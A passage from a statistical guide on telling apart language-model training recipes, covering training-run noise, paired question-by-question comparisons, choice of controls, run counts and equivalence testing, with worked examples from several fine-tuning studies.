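| Gkountouras and colleagues, AMC | 83 × 32 | 3 | 3.5–4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 30 × 32 | 4 | at most 9.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
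| Madaan and colleagues, MMLU | 14,042 × 1 | 10 | 0.4 | none | 0.6 |
| Madaan and colleagues, HellaSwag | 10,042 × 1 | 10 | 0.5 | none | 0.2 |
| Chakma and colleagues, set of hard problems | 1,023 × 32 | 5 | none, same problems | 20% disagreement | 25% disagreement |

The last column includes evaluation noise. If we subtract it where we can, every estimate of σ_T except the Greek one is about 1 point or less. Question noise varies much more, from 0.4 points to several points, mainly because the benchmarks differ in size.

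Benchmark size therefore explains much of the disagreement about which source is larger. In the running example, increasing the number of questions from 200 to 4,000 would reduce the standard error for one finished model from 2.2 to 0.5 points. A σ_T of 0.5 points would therefore be the smaller source below about 4,000 questions and the larger source above that. With a σ_T of 4 points, as in the Greek study, training would already be the larger source at about 65 questions. The small tests in the pretraining data are consistent with the variance formula behind these figures. COPA and HumanEval, with 100 and 164 questions, have the largest spreads between seeds but ratios of only about 0.5.

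### What else could explain the differences

The Greek and Nepali studies found very different amounts of training-run noise, although their scores are not on the same scale. Test set size cannot explain the difference, because each study used 1,000 items. It also cannot explain why the same ten pretrained models varied more on one version of MMLU than on another.

*Answer format* is the explanation with the most direct test. In standard MMLU, the model is given four lettered options and picks a letter. In the cloze version, Madaan and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. The questions and models are the same, but the spread between seeds falls from 0.57 points with letters to 0.22 with the cloze version. However, the ten models scored 25.9% with letters, which is no better than guessing, and 37.5% with the cloze version. The comparison therefore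 shows that a format the model has not yet learned to use adds noise, but not that letters are noisier for a capable model. In a larger model trained for longer, the score with letters jumped after about 800 billion tokens and overtook the cloze score.

Formatting may also explain part of the 7.7-point gap in the Greek study, where the low-scoring run left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers. Later reinforcement learning cut the omission rate in a released version of the model from 24% to 2.5%, while the rate stayed flat in a control with random rewards. Repeating the three-seed experiment with the format corrected would show how much of the gap remains.

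*Recipe stability* is a plausible explanation but largely untested. The Greek and Nepali studies each had a run that went wrong in a recognisable way, and one such run can dominate a standard deviation calculated from three. Longer fine-tuning also gives runs more time to drift apart. The Greek models had about 1,800 updates and the Nepali models 3,375, compared with about a dozen for the method that varied by 0.4 points on AMC. LoRA alone cannot explain the differences in spread, since the studies that used it include both the largest and the smallest spreads between fine-tuning runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also suggest that their type of model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, may amplify differences between seeds, but they did not train a dense model for comparison. Testing any of these ideas would require many runs of two recipes that differ in one respect, scored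 on the same questions.

*Temperature* may matter because greedy decoding turns a small preference into a definite answer. Suppose a model slightly prefers "true" to "unknown" on a whole class of questions, and a new training seed slightly reverses that preference. The probabilities barely change, but every greedy answer in the class flips. With sampling at temperature 1, the score would change only slightly. The collapse on "true" items in the Greek study could have happened this way. The Greek and Nepali studies both used greedy decoding throughout, while the fine-tuning studies with smaller spreads took several samples per question. The two groups therefore differ in decoding as well as in recipe and benchmark.

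The pretraining data allow a partial test, because Madaan and colleagues also scored the same ten models by the probability they gave to the correct answer. On ARC-C, a set of science questions, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.87 points for accuracy and 0.07 points for probability. They recommend continuous scores like this one because the ratio of the average score to the noise was higher for them on every test. But the average score includes what guessing would earn. On ARC-C, the average probability was only 1.8 points above the guessing level, while the average accuracy was 14.7 points above it. If the guessing level is subtracted, probability has the higher ratio on three (ARC-C, COPA and SIQA) of the six multiple-choice tests where the models did clearly better than chance, and the lower ratio on the other three. Scoring by probability removes the rounding and so reduces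 the noise between seeds, but it can reduce the differences between good and bad models by just as much.

Testing the temperature explanation for the Greek models would require no further training. Researchers could sample several answers from each of the three existing models on the same 1,000 questions and check whether the low-scoring run is still 7 points behind.

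## Whether two models trained once each can be told apart

People usually compare benchmark scores, so they need an error bar for the difference. In the running example, the treated model scores 4 points higher than its control, with one training run per recipe and 10 samples per model for each of the same 200 questions. The meaning of that lead depends on how much noise remains when both models answer the same questions, and on how much another training run would change either score.

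### Comparing two models question by question

If two models answer separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores add up:

SE²_unpaired = SE²_A + SE²_B.

Most comparisons give both models the same questions, so this formula usually overestimates the uncertainty. Wang explains why with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty affected both, so the same 10-point gap is better evidence of a difference in ability.

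A *paired comparison* works with the difference on each question. Let d_i be the treated model's average mark on question i minus the control's, and d̄ the average of these differences. Then

SE²_paired = [1/(N(N − 1))] Σ_i (d_i − d̄)².

This is the formula based on question means from the single-model case, applied to differences. Let x_A and x_B be the two models' expected scores on a question. The variance of one difference is

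Var(d_i) = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B) + 2σ_e²/K,

if both models have the same sampling variance. The covariance is positive whenever the two models tend to find the same questions hard, and it then makes the paired standard error smaller than the unpaired one. Sampling errors add nothing to the covariance, because each model generates its answers independently of the other. If both models also have the same variance between questions, and λ is the correlation between their expected scores,

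SE²_paired = [2σ_q²(1 − λ) + 2σ_e²/K]/N.

If λ is 0.8 in the running example, both terms in the brackets are 1/30. The paired standard error is then √(1/3000), or 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 points unpaired.

Miller illustrates the gain from pairing with two models that are scored by probability, which removes sampling noise, and whose scores have a correlation λ of 0.5. He reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12, a cut of one half. Without sampling noise, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − λ, so it has no effect when λ is zero and increases the variance when λ is negative. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and calls the reduction in variance "free".

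A reader who has only the published standard errors can still compute the paired one if the report also gives the correlation between the two models' question averages:

SE²_paired = SE²_A + SE²_B − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation.

Miller recommends publishing that correlation for this reason. Sampling noise makes it lower than λ. In the running example, it is 0.67 with ten samples per question and 0.27 with one.

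With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the calculation reduces to counting. Let W_A be the number of questions that only the first model got right, and W_B the number that only the second got right. Wang shows that the ratio of the difference to its standard error, called *z*, is approximately

z = (W_A − W_B)/√(W_A + W_B).

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. In Wang's example of 50 and 52 correct answers out of 100, two models whose successes are unrelated would disagree on about 50 questions, and z would be 2/√50, or 0.28. If the second model solved everything the first did and two more, z would be 1.4. Two disagreements are too few for the normal approximation, but the difference would not be significant under an exact test either.

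### Pairing and averaging work best together

Wang calculated how large a difference between two typical models must be to reach significance on HumanEval's 164 problems when the models score near 50%.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
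| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing removes the variation in question difficulty that the models share, and averaging over samples reduces sampling noise, but neither method addresses the other source of error. In the running example, with one sample per question, pairing lowers the standard error only from 5.0 points to 4.3. With ten samples per question, pairing lowers it from 3.2 points to 1.8.

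Averaging repeated samples is worthwhile because sampling usually accounts for most of the noise in a paired comparison. Wang measured the noise from sampling and from questions on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, the part of the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the part due to sampling. The balance depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling accounted for most of the noise at temperature 0.8 and questions accounted for most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

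As a rule of thumb, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is close to the standard error of one score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of questions. On a benchmark of 500 questions where two models score near 50%, that is 2.2 points, so a difference needs to exceed about 4.4 points to tell the models apart. The rule follows if both models have the same chance u of solving a given question, and u has a U-shaped beta distribution that puts many questions near 0 or 1. The variance of a difference is then the average of 2u(1 − u), which equals p(1 − p). Wang found more noise than this on multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance.

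Pairing helped less when Mandujano Reyes compared six older open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, with one answer per model to each question. It lowered the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 to 1.3 points, but 5 of the 15 differences between models were significant with or without it. His method fits one statistical model to all the scores, with an effect for each language model and each question, and it reproduces the paired test when there are only two language models. His first attempt included effects for the 14 subjects but not for individual questions, and it lost nearly all the benefit of pairing.

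Wang also applied both methods to two training curves on SWE-bench Verified that started from the same checkpoint. An unpaired analysis could not separate them. Pairing gave a z of 1.7, and averaging each question's marks over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The question part of the standard error was about a sixth of the sampling part, so averaging five answers should raise z by a factor of 2.1, which matches the observed increase.

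Greater precision makes even trivial differences significant. Wang imagines two models, one that solves each of 100 questions with probability 60% and one with probability 61%. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, too large to tell the models apart. With enough answers per question, the 1-point difference becomes significant. A difference caused by luck in training can become significant in the same way. A z of 3.5 is strong evidence that one SWE-bench model is better than the other, but each curve came from one training run, so luck in training could explain the difference.

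### Adding the training run to the difference

To include training, the five-term model needs two more terms for the treated recipe. Let Δ be the average effect of the treatment, and H_i the amount by which its effect on question i differs from Δ. With R runs of each recipe, the difference between the two average scores has the variance

Var(difference) = 2σ_T²/R + [σ_H² + 2σ_I²/R + 2σ_e²/(RK)]/N,

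where σ_H² is the variance of H_i over questions. The formula assumes that the recipes have equally variable runs and that these runs are independent.

Question difficulty Q_i cancels because both recipes are tested on the same questions. In its place is σ_H², the variance of the treatment's effect across questions. A treatment that helps with algebra and hurts geometry will look better or worse depending on the mix of questions, however many times the team trains. More runs reduce every term except σ_H²/N, and more questions reduce every term except 2σ_T²/R.

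With one run per recipe, the paired standard error covers everything in the square brackets. The differences d_i vary from question to question because of H_i, the run-specific effects I_ri and sampling error, so their spread measures all three. The spread does not measure σ_T, because the shift T_r changes a model's score on every question by the same amount. It therefore changes d̄ and each d_i equally and cancels in d_i − d̄.

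The measured difference is therefore an estimate of Δ plus the gap between the two runs' shifts, and the answers can't be used to separate the two. A useless treatment with a lucky run can produce the same data as a useful treatment with an average run. Bootstrapping the questions or collecting more samples only measures the sum more precisely. The value of σ_T has to come from other training runs, preferably repeats of the same control, or failing that, earlier experiments with a similar recipe. The published estimates in the previous section are a last resort, since they range from well under 1 point to about 4.

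### The running example with its 4-point lead

The table shows the standard error and z for the 4-point lead under each calculation. The last column gives 2.8 standard errors, the smallest true difference that would produce a significant result with 80% probability.

| Calculation | Standard error | z | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, all answers pooled | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
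| Clustered by question, unpaired | 3.2 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| Paired, these 200 questions only | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Paired, new questions | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Paired, new questions and new runs, σ_T = 1 point | 2.3 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Paired, new questions and new runs, σ_T = 2 points | 3.4 | 1.2 | 9.4 |

The treated model clearly beats the control on these 200 questions and would probably beat it on similar ones. The team can't tell whether the treatment would produce the better model again, because it has not measured how much scores vary between training runs. The naive calculation also gives a significant result, but only because two mistakes partly offset each other. It treats repeated answers to the same question as independent, which makes the standard error too small, and it ignores the pairing of the two models' scores by question, which makes the standard error too large.

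Instead of assuming a value of σ_T, the team can work out how large it may be before the result stops being significant. For a measured difference d, the limit is

√[(d²/1.96² − SE²_paired)/2],

which is 0.65 points here. The fine-tuning studies on mathematics found values of about this size, so the team cannot dismiss training luck without measuring it.

Repeating only the control has limited benefit, because the single treated run still contributes its own σ_T. In the earlier example, three control runs had a standard deviation of 2 points. If the team compares its single treated model with their average, and the treatment moves all questions alike, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1 + 1/3), or 2.3 points. Because the spread is estimated from only three runs, the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the treated model would have to lead by 9.9 points to be told apart from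 the control. More control runs would lower the multiplier.

Enlarging the benchmark also eventually stops helping. With unlimited questions and samples but one run per recipe, the standard error of the difference is √2 × σ_T. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ_T, or about 2.8σ_T, to be significant, and a true difference must be about 4σ_T to have an 80% chance of being detected. That is about 4 points if σ_T is 1 point, and about 16 if σ_T is 4 points, as in the Greek study.

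### Pooling several benchmarks

Teams often evaluate both models on many benchmarks and combine the results. Wang suggests computing z for each benchmark, checking whether the values agree, and combining them as

z̄ = Σ_j w_j z_j / √(Σ_j w_j²),

where the weight w_j reflects how much benchmark j matters. Equal weights are his default. This prevents a small, noisy benchmark from disturbing the result as much as it would in a plain average of scores.

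Pooling benchmarks reduces question noise because each benchmark has its own questions, but it does not reduce a run shift that the benchmarks share, because all the scores come from the same two training runs. If the treated run happened to turn out well in general, its model will score higher on most benchmarks, and that agreement will look like evidence that the treatment works.

Pooling can therefore make false positives more likely. Suppose a treatment with no effect is tested on ten benchmarks like the one in the running example, and a σ_T of 1 point affects all ten equally. On one benchmark, the paired test that ignores training finds a significant difference 12% of the time instead of 5%. On all ten together, its standard error falls from 1.8 to 0.6 points while the gap between the two runs stays the same, so the false positive rate rises to 46%.

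Shifts that differ between benchmarks do average out. The failed Greek run lost most of its points on one class of logic question, so those questions would have lowered its average score less in a wider set of tests. To find out how much of a shift the benchmarks share, a team needs to train the same recipe several times and score each run on every benchmark.

### How many runs each recipe needs

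If s is the standard deviation of single-run scores on the benchmark, the number of runs per recipe needed to detect a true difference Δ with 80% probability is about

R = 2[(1.96 + 0.84)s/Δ]² = 15.7(s/Δ)².

For a difference as large as s, that means 16 runs of each recipe, and halving the difference quadruples the number. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set the probability of detection at 90%, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points (8 and 30 at 80%). They could not do enough runs for either effect, and they call that infeasibility a finding in itself.

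The 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect could take from 3 to about 400 runs. The calculation also uses the normal distribution, so it slightly underestimates the number of runs when only a few are needed.

In the running example, if the treatment affects all questions alike, detecting a true 4-point effect would take three runs per recipe when σ_T is 1 point and six when it is 2. Whether to spend money on more runs or more questions also depends on σ_T. When σ_T is 2 points, training each recipe a second time lowers the standard error from 3.4 to 2.4 points, while unlimited questions would lower it only to 2.8. When σ_T is 1 point, a second run lowers the standard error to 1.6 points, and unlimited questions would lower it to 1.4.

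Single runs are no better at showing that two recipes are equal. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning and another on the same number chosen at random. The first scored 69.5 and the second 69.0, and they conclude that data selection does nothing. If their 4.4-point standard deviation applies here, the 95% interval for the effect extends about 12 points either side of the half-point difference. The experiment gives no reason to select data this way, but it could easily have missed a benefit of several points.

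### Comparisons that changed when researchers trained again

Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that training the Greek model a third time with the same configuration invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. One accuracy effect survived, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training on data without reasoning. It is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between their seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models, and they report a p-value of 0.0008.

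Xu and colleagues found that a comparison between two self-training methods reversed. One method, STaR, trains a model on its own solutions that reach the known correct answer. The other has no answer key and keeps the solutions that agree with the majority answer. The researchers counted how many problems each method lost for every problem it gained, so lower is better.

| Training seed | STaR: lost per gained | Majority vote: lost per gained | Majority vote: change in accuracy |
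|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.55 | +4.0 |
| Second | 0.74 | 1.53 | −2.8 |
| Third | 0.45 | 1.33 | −1.0 |

The first seed alone would have suggested that majority voting does less damage, but the next two suggest the opposite. The accuracy changes range over 6.8 points, far more than sampling can explain. With 128 samples for each of 175 problems, sampling adds at most about half a point to the standard error of a change. The random choice of problems doesn't explain the range either, because the comparison used a matched set.

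Xu and colleagues also report that pooling the problems from the two extra seeds into one test gives a p-value of 0.0076 for the difference between the methods. They do not use this result as evidence because the test treats the seeds as fixed, so it would count many problems from two runs as many independent observations.

### Choosing the best of several recipes

Luck matters more when a team tries many recipes and reports the best one. Chen and colleagues analyse a search over m recipes whose scores each have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If all the recipes are equally good, the gap between the best and worst scores still grows with m, approaching 2σ√(2 log m) for very large searches, and repeating the search would pick the same winner with probability 1/m.

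The formula overstates the gap for small searches. For six equally good recipes, it gives 3.8σ, while the exact average is 2.5σ. In the running example with a σ_T of 1 point, single-run scores on the same 200 questions have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A team that picked the best and worst scorers from six equally good recipes would therefore still see a difference of 4.1 points on average.

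The order effect that shrank when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment came from such a search. Of the six pairs of skills they compared, algebra and combinatorics had the largest effect, 6.2 points, above the 5.4 points they considered detectable with three seeds. Two repeats gave much smaller effects, which they describe as a reversal, though only one changed sign. The effect changed sign between repetitions in two of the six pairs.

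Selection is probably only part of the explanation. The standard error was 1.9 points by the paper's estimate of seed noise. If all six true effects were zero, the chance that any of the six estimates would reach 6.2 points is below 1%. Either the first result was a rare chance event, or results vary more between full repetitions of this experiment than between seeds within it.

Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation. For comparisons with one run per recipe, they put the smallest detectable effect at 3.1 points for a pair chosen in advance and 14.4 points for the pair that the search selected. Both figures appear too high by a factor of √2. They multiply by √2 to account for comparing two recipes, but the spread they start from is already the spread of a difference. Without that factor, the figures are about 2.2 and 10.2 points, so the effect must still be much larger to be detectable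 when a search selected the pair.

Testing every pair in a group of models creates the same problem without any training. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair was significant in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. On the MMLU-Pro data, only three of the five significant pairs remained significant after the correction. Such a correction must count every comparison the team made, including those left out of the paper, and it still assumes that the standard error covers the right sources of noise.

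### Effects that are large compared with the noise

Some differences of 4 or 5 points are well established. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied models that write by filling in masked words and can later revise them. Standard training gives such a model no practice at spotting visible wrong words, so the treatment replaced some visible words with random wrong ones and trained the model to restore the originals. The control model was trained with the same data, settings and number of steps.

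In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters was trained three times under a treatment recipe and three times under a control recipe, then tested on repairing programs with one wrong token. After one round of revision, the treated models repaired 18.9% of programs and the controls 13.9%. After four rounds, they repaired 28.6% and 24.3%. Every treated model beat every control. If the recipes were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other 10% of the time by chance. The stronger evidence is that runs of the same recipe differed so little, with standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.8 percentage points.

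The table compares this result with others from the same sources. The standard errors come from variation between runs or repetitions, so they do not fully account for the variation that new questions would add. The value for the Greek study is its single-run standard deviation multiplied by √2.

| Comparison | Runs behind it | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, largest single-run effect | 1 per recipe | 6.3 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
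| Chen and colleagues, algebra or combinatorics first | 3 repetitions | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, skills mixed or in sequence | 6 pairs × 3 seeds | 4.8 | 0.6 | 8.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, stronger teacher or majority vote, AIME | 3 per recipe | 13.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, four rounds of revision | 3 per recipe | 4.3 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, one round of revision | 3 per recipe | 5.0 | 0.35 | 14 |

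The 6.3-point effect is larger than three of the four well-supported ones, but no larger than its standard error. In one set of experiments by Chen and colleagues, mixing two skills during training beat teaching them in sequence by 4.8 points, summed over both skills, and mixing did better in all six pairs. The order effect was 6.2 points at first but fell to 2.2 when averaged over three repetitions. In the AIME comparison, learning from a stronger model raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points on every seed, while majority voting changed it by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

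With only three runs per recipe, the ratio must be at least 2.8, rather than 2, if both recipes vary equally, and as much as 4.3 if one varies much more than the other. The results from Zhang and colleagues exceed both thresholds.

They also tested the treatment on larger models, but trained each recipe only once. After one round of revision, the treated version of an 8-billion-parameter model led by 12.4 points. Leaving question noise aside, σ_T would have to exceed about 4.5 points to make that lead insignificant, more than the Greek study found and several times the spread in the smaller models. After four rounds, the lead was 1.4 points, which a σ_T of 0.5 would be enough to explain. A 16-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points over its control on MATH-500, where Zhang and colleagues put the standard error of a score at up to 2.2 points. That gain does not clearly exceed even the question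 noise, so it could easily disappear in a second training run.

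## What a comparison with a control can and cannot show

In the running example, the control is a second model trained the same way but without the treatment. Other studies compare a treated model with the untrained original, or with a model trained on something irrelevant. Each kind of control rules out a different explanation for a change in score.

### Three kinds of control

| Control | Noise that repeating it exposes | What a clear difference supports |
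|---|---|---|
| The untrained model, evaluated again | sampling | This trained model answers these questions differently from the original. |
| The control recipe, trained again with new seeds | sampling and training runs | The change of recipe matters, beyond the luck of one run. |
| A model trained on neutral data or with a random reward | sampling and, if trained several times, training runs | The content of the treatment matters, beyond the effects of training in general. |

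All three controls usually answer the same fixed questions as the treated model, so the error bar for a claim about other questions must also include the noise from the choice of questions.

Comparing a model with a control fine-tuned on neutral data removes the systematic effect of fine-tuning itself, since almost any fine-tuning can change a model's style, answer length or caution. Retraining the model measures the random variation between runs. A single control run is also subject to this variation, so it is best to train the control several times too.

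The choice of control can considerably change the measured size of an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and trained a control on secure code. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the original model scored 75.5%, the model trained on flawed code 63.5% and the control 83.0%. The model trained on flawed code therefore scored 12.0 points below the original and 19.5 below the control. The second difference is larger because training on secure code raised the score. The 12.0-point difference is the relevant one for deciding whether to replace the original model, while the 19.5-point difference measures the effect of training on flawed code rather than secure code.

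### A model that improves without training

Xu and colleagues examined a statistic meant to show whether training gives a model new abilities. The statistic is the share of problems solved at least once by the trained model, among those the original model never solved in 128 samples. The unchanged model described earlier scores 28% on this statistic, because it solved 7 of 25 such problems when evaluated again.

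The cause is sampling noise. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of never solving it in the first evaluation and a 63% chance of solving it at least once in the second.

All seven successes were single correct answers, so requiring two correct answers lowered the rate to zero for this pair of evaluations. That seemed to fix the statistic, but it was only one comparison on 25 problems. Every training experiment in the study had started with an evaluation of the same untrained model, which gave 11 independent evaluations. Each could serve as the "before" for the ten others, giving 110 comparisons in which the model had not changed.

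| Correct answers required | Share of unsolved problems "gained" without training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

When two correct answers were required, self-training by majority vote scored 4.8%, slightly less than the untrained model's average. That score would look like a small gain if the untrained model really scored zero. When one correct answer was required, the self-training methods scored between 17% and 36%, within the untrained model's range of 0 to 36%. Models that learned from a stronger teacher scored 55% to 67%, well above that range.

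The 110 comparisons reuse 11 evaluations, so they carry much less information than 110 independent ones would. With four evaluations, the estimate of 5.8% could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. Xu and colleagues needed nine evaluations to stay within 2 points of the full result.

They replace the threshold with a separate test for each problem. They pool the 11 evaluations of the untrained model into 1,408 samples per problem and test whether the trained model's success rate is higher, correcting for the fact that they test 60 problems. To check the method, they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model. They found no gains in any of the 11 cases, which is still compatible with false alarms in up to 24% of evaluations.

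An untrained control also needs as many evaluations as the trained model. On 1,163 problems chosen to be neither very easy nor very hard for the model, the untrained model appeared to lose 5 problems it could solve before when it had two evaluations. With four evaluations, the number each trained model had, it appeared to lose 8. The model trained with STaR lost 106, although its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Sampling noise cannot explain a loss of that size. The untrained control can't show whether another STaR run would lose as many problems, or whether training on unrelated text would have done the same damage.

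### One treated run against several control runs

Researchers can often afford to repeat a cheap control but not an expensive treatment. The earlier calculation for one treated run and three control runs extends to any number R of control runs. Let s be the standard deviation between the control runs. If both recipes vary equally between runs, the gap between the treated score and the average of the controls on the same questions is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

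t × s × √(1 + 1/R),

where t comes from the t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Control runs | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6s |
| 3 | 5.0s |
| 5 | 3.0s |
| 10 | 2.4s |
| 25 | 2.1s |

For the three Greek runs, where s was 4.4 points, a single model trained with a new recipe would have to score about 22 points above or below their average. Two more control runs would reduce the required difference a great deal, but going beyond about ten would reduce it only a little more.

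If a team can train six models in total, training three with each recipe is better than training one treated model and five controls. The difference needed falls from 3.0s to about 2.3s, and the team can see whether the treated runs vary as much as the controls.

With one treated run, nobody can check the assumption that both recipes have the same standard deviation. If the treated recipe has twice the standard deviation of the control, a treatment that doesn't change mean accuracy will appear significant 21% of the time with five control runs, instead of 5%. Recipes can differ this much even when they share a base model and a budget. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, accuracy changes over three seeds had a range of 1.3 points for STaR and 6.8 points for majority voting.

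The formula also assumes normally distributed scores, which is doubtful for a recipe that occasionally fails. Without that assumption, the team can use only the ranking of the runs. If the treatment does nothing, the treated run has a 1 in R + 1 chance of scoring highest when there are R controls, which is 25% with three controls. The team would need 19 controls to bring this down to 5%.

### The random-reward control in the Greek study

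Reinforcement learning needs a special control because a model may improve even when the reward carries no information. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite earlier work in which random rewards produced most of the gain that a real reward did in the same family of models.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos started four training runs from one fine-tuned Greek model. Three rewarded correct answers, the requested format and finishing within the length limit. One of these also rewarded reasoning in the language of the question, and another rewarded following instructions about which language to reason in. The fourth gave random rewards. All four used the same 2,000 prompts, data order and seed. Before training, they committed to withdrawing any result that the random-reward run also produced.

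| Result, in % | Before | Random reward | Real reward | With language reward | With instruction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without the requested final line | 24.1 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Answers leaked into the reasoning | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reasoned in English when told to | 44.8 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 45.9 | 53.9 |
| Accuracy | 73.7 | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.0 |

The random-reward run stayed close to the starting model on every measure, so extra training steps alone do not explain the better formatting. But each kind of reward had only one run, so the experiment does not measure training-run noise (σ_T). The 19.6-point gap in missing final lines between the random reward and the first real reward would stop being significant if σ_T were about 7 points, according to the formula from the previous section.

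The formatting result is probably sound, because all four reinforcement learning runs started from the same fine-tuned model and the three with real rewards ended close together. The omission rate had varied by far more than 7 points between the three original fine-tuning seeds, from 3% to 41%, but that spread is the wrong comparison for runs that share a starting model.

The evidence on obeying language instructions is weaker. The run that rewarded obedience finished 9.8 points above the random-reward run. A σ_T of about 3 points would be enough to make that gap statistically insignificant, and nobody has measured σ_T for this kind of training.

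Kirouane and Petrocheilos make no claim about accuracy, because the gains of 3.3 to 3.5 points are smaller than the 7.7-point gap between their fine-tuning seeds. This may be too cautious, since that gap also comes from fine-tuning. However, the close agreement between the three rewarded runs is weak evidence, because they shared a seed and data order, and the same chance effects may have influenced all three. Repeating the random-reward run and one rewarded run with new seeds would settle the question better than adding more kinds of reward.

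### Controls inside the same training run

Some experiments can place the treatment and the control in one model. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied what happens when benchmark questions leak into training data. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on data containing 100 mathematics questions, and kept another 100 questions from the same benchmark out of training. The effect of the leak is the change on the leaked questions minus the change on the held-out questions.

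This subtraction cancels a run shift T_r that moves all questions equally, along with any general effect of fine-tuning, which can be large. Accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 9 points in one run of a Qwen model and by 34 points in one run of an OLMo model. A before-and-after comparison without a control would have mixed these losses with the benefit of the leak.

Each model was trained with four seeds. On average, leaking a question raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording (95% interval 18 to 33) and by 19 points on paraphrases the model had never seen (13 to 26). These effects still varied between runs of the same model, by 8 to 9 points on the leaked wording and by 1 to 16 points on paraphrases.

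Opoku and Banahene therefore add a seed term to their intervals. Like the Multi-Bootstrap, their method uses the same resampled questions for every run, but it adds random variation instead of resampling the runs. They estimate the size of that variation from the four runs of each model.

In this experiment, the seed term is small compared with question noise. The Qwen model's scores span 8 points over four runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points for a single run, or 2 for the average of the four runs. The total standard error on the leaked wording is about 7 points, so seeds contribute less than a tenth of the variance. This explains why three extra seeds per model did not narrow the interval for the main result, the share of the gain that carries over to paraphrases. That share is estimated at 76%, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

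The within-model control works only if leaking some questions does not affect the model's performance on the others. Opoku and Banahene found signs of such an effect in a separate experiment that compared whole training runs, with ten seeds per condition. They trained the control on other arithmetic problems so that general practice would not count as an effect of the leak. They measured how much better the model did on the published wording than on rewritten versions.

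Leaking the exact questions increased this advantage by 2.0 points in a SmolLM2 model (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4) and by 4.3 points in a Qwen model (−1.8 to 10.4). The Qwen runs varied about four times as much, so ten runs per condition were enough to detect the smaller increase in SmolLM2 but not the larger one in Qwen.

### When a result is "no different from the control"

Suppose the treated model in the running example had led by only 0.5 points, with σ_T at 2 points. The standard error for new questions and new runs is 3.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +7 points. A paper could correctly report no significant difference, but the treatment might still help or harm by several points.

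To claim that two recipes perform about equally well, a team can use *equivalence testing*. Before looking at the results, it chooses a margin M, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then tests whether the data rule out a true difference of −M or lower, and whether they rule out one of M or higher. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the team can claim that the difference is within the margin. In practice, the team checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between −M and M. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

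In this example the 90% interval is −5.0 to 6.0, so the team could claim equivalence only if it had chosen a margin above 6 points. The team must choose the margin before seeing the result, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough.

If the treatment truly has no effect, the number of runs per recipe needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence is about

R = 17(s/M)².

This is slightly more than it takes to detect a true difference of size M. With an s of 2.4 points, as in the example, a margin of 4 points takes 7 runs of each recipe, and a margin of 2 points takes about 25.

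It also helps to report how often the study would have detected a real effect. Opoku and Banahene tested five public models on two benchmarks for an advantage on the published wording, and none of the ten results met their rule for claiming one. When they added an artificial 10-point advantage to the data, the same rule detected it in only 5% of simulated audits on one benchmark and 11% on the other. Their ten null results therefore rule out only very large advantages.

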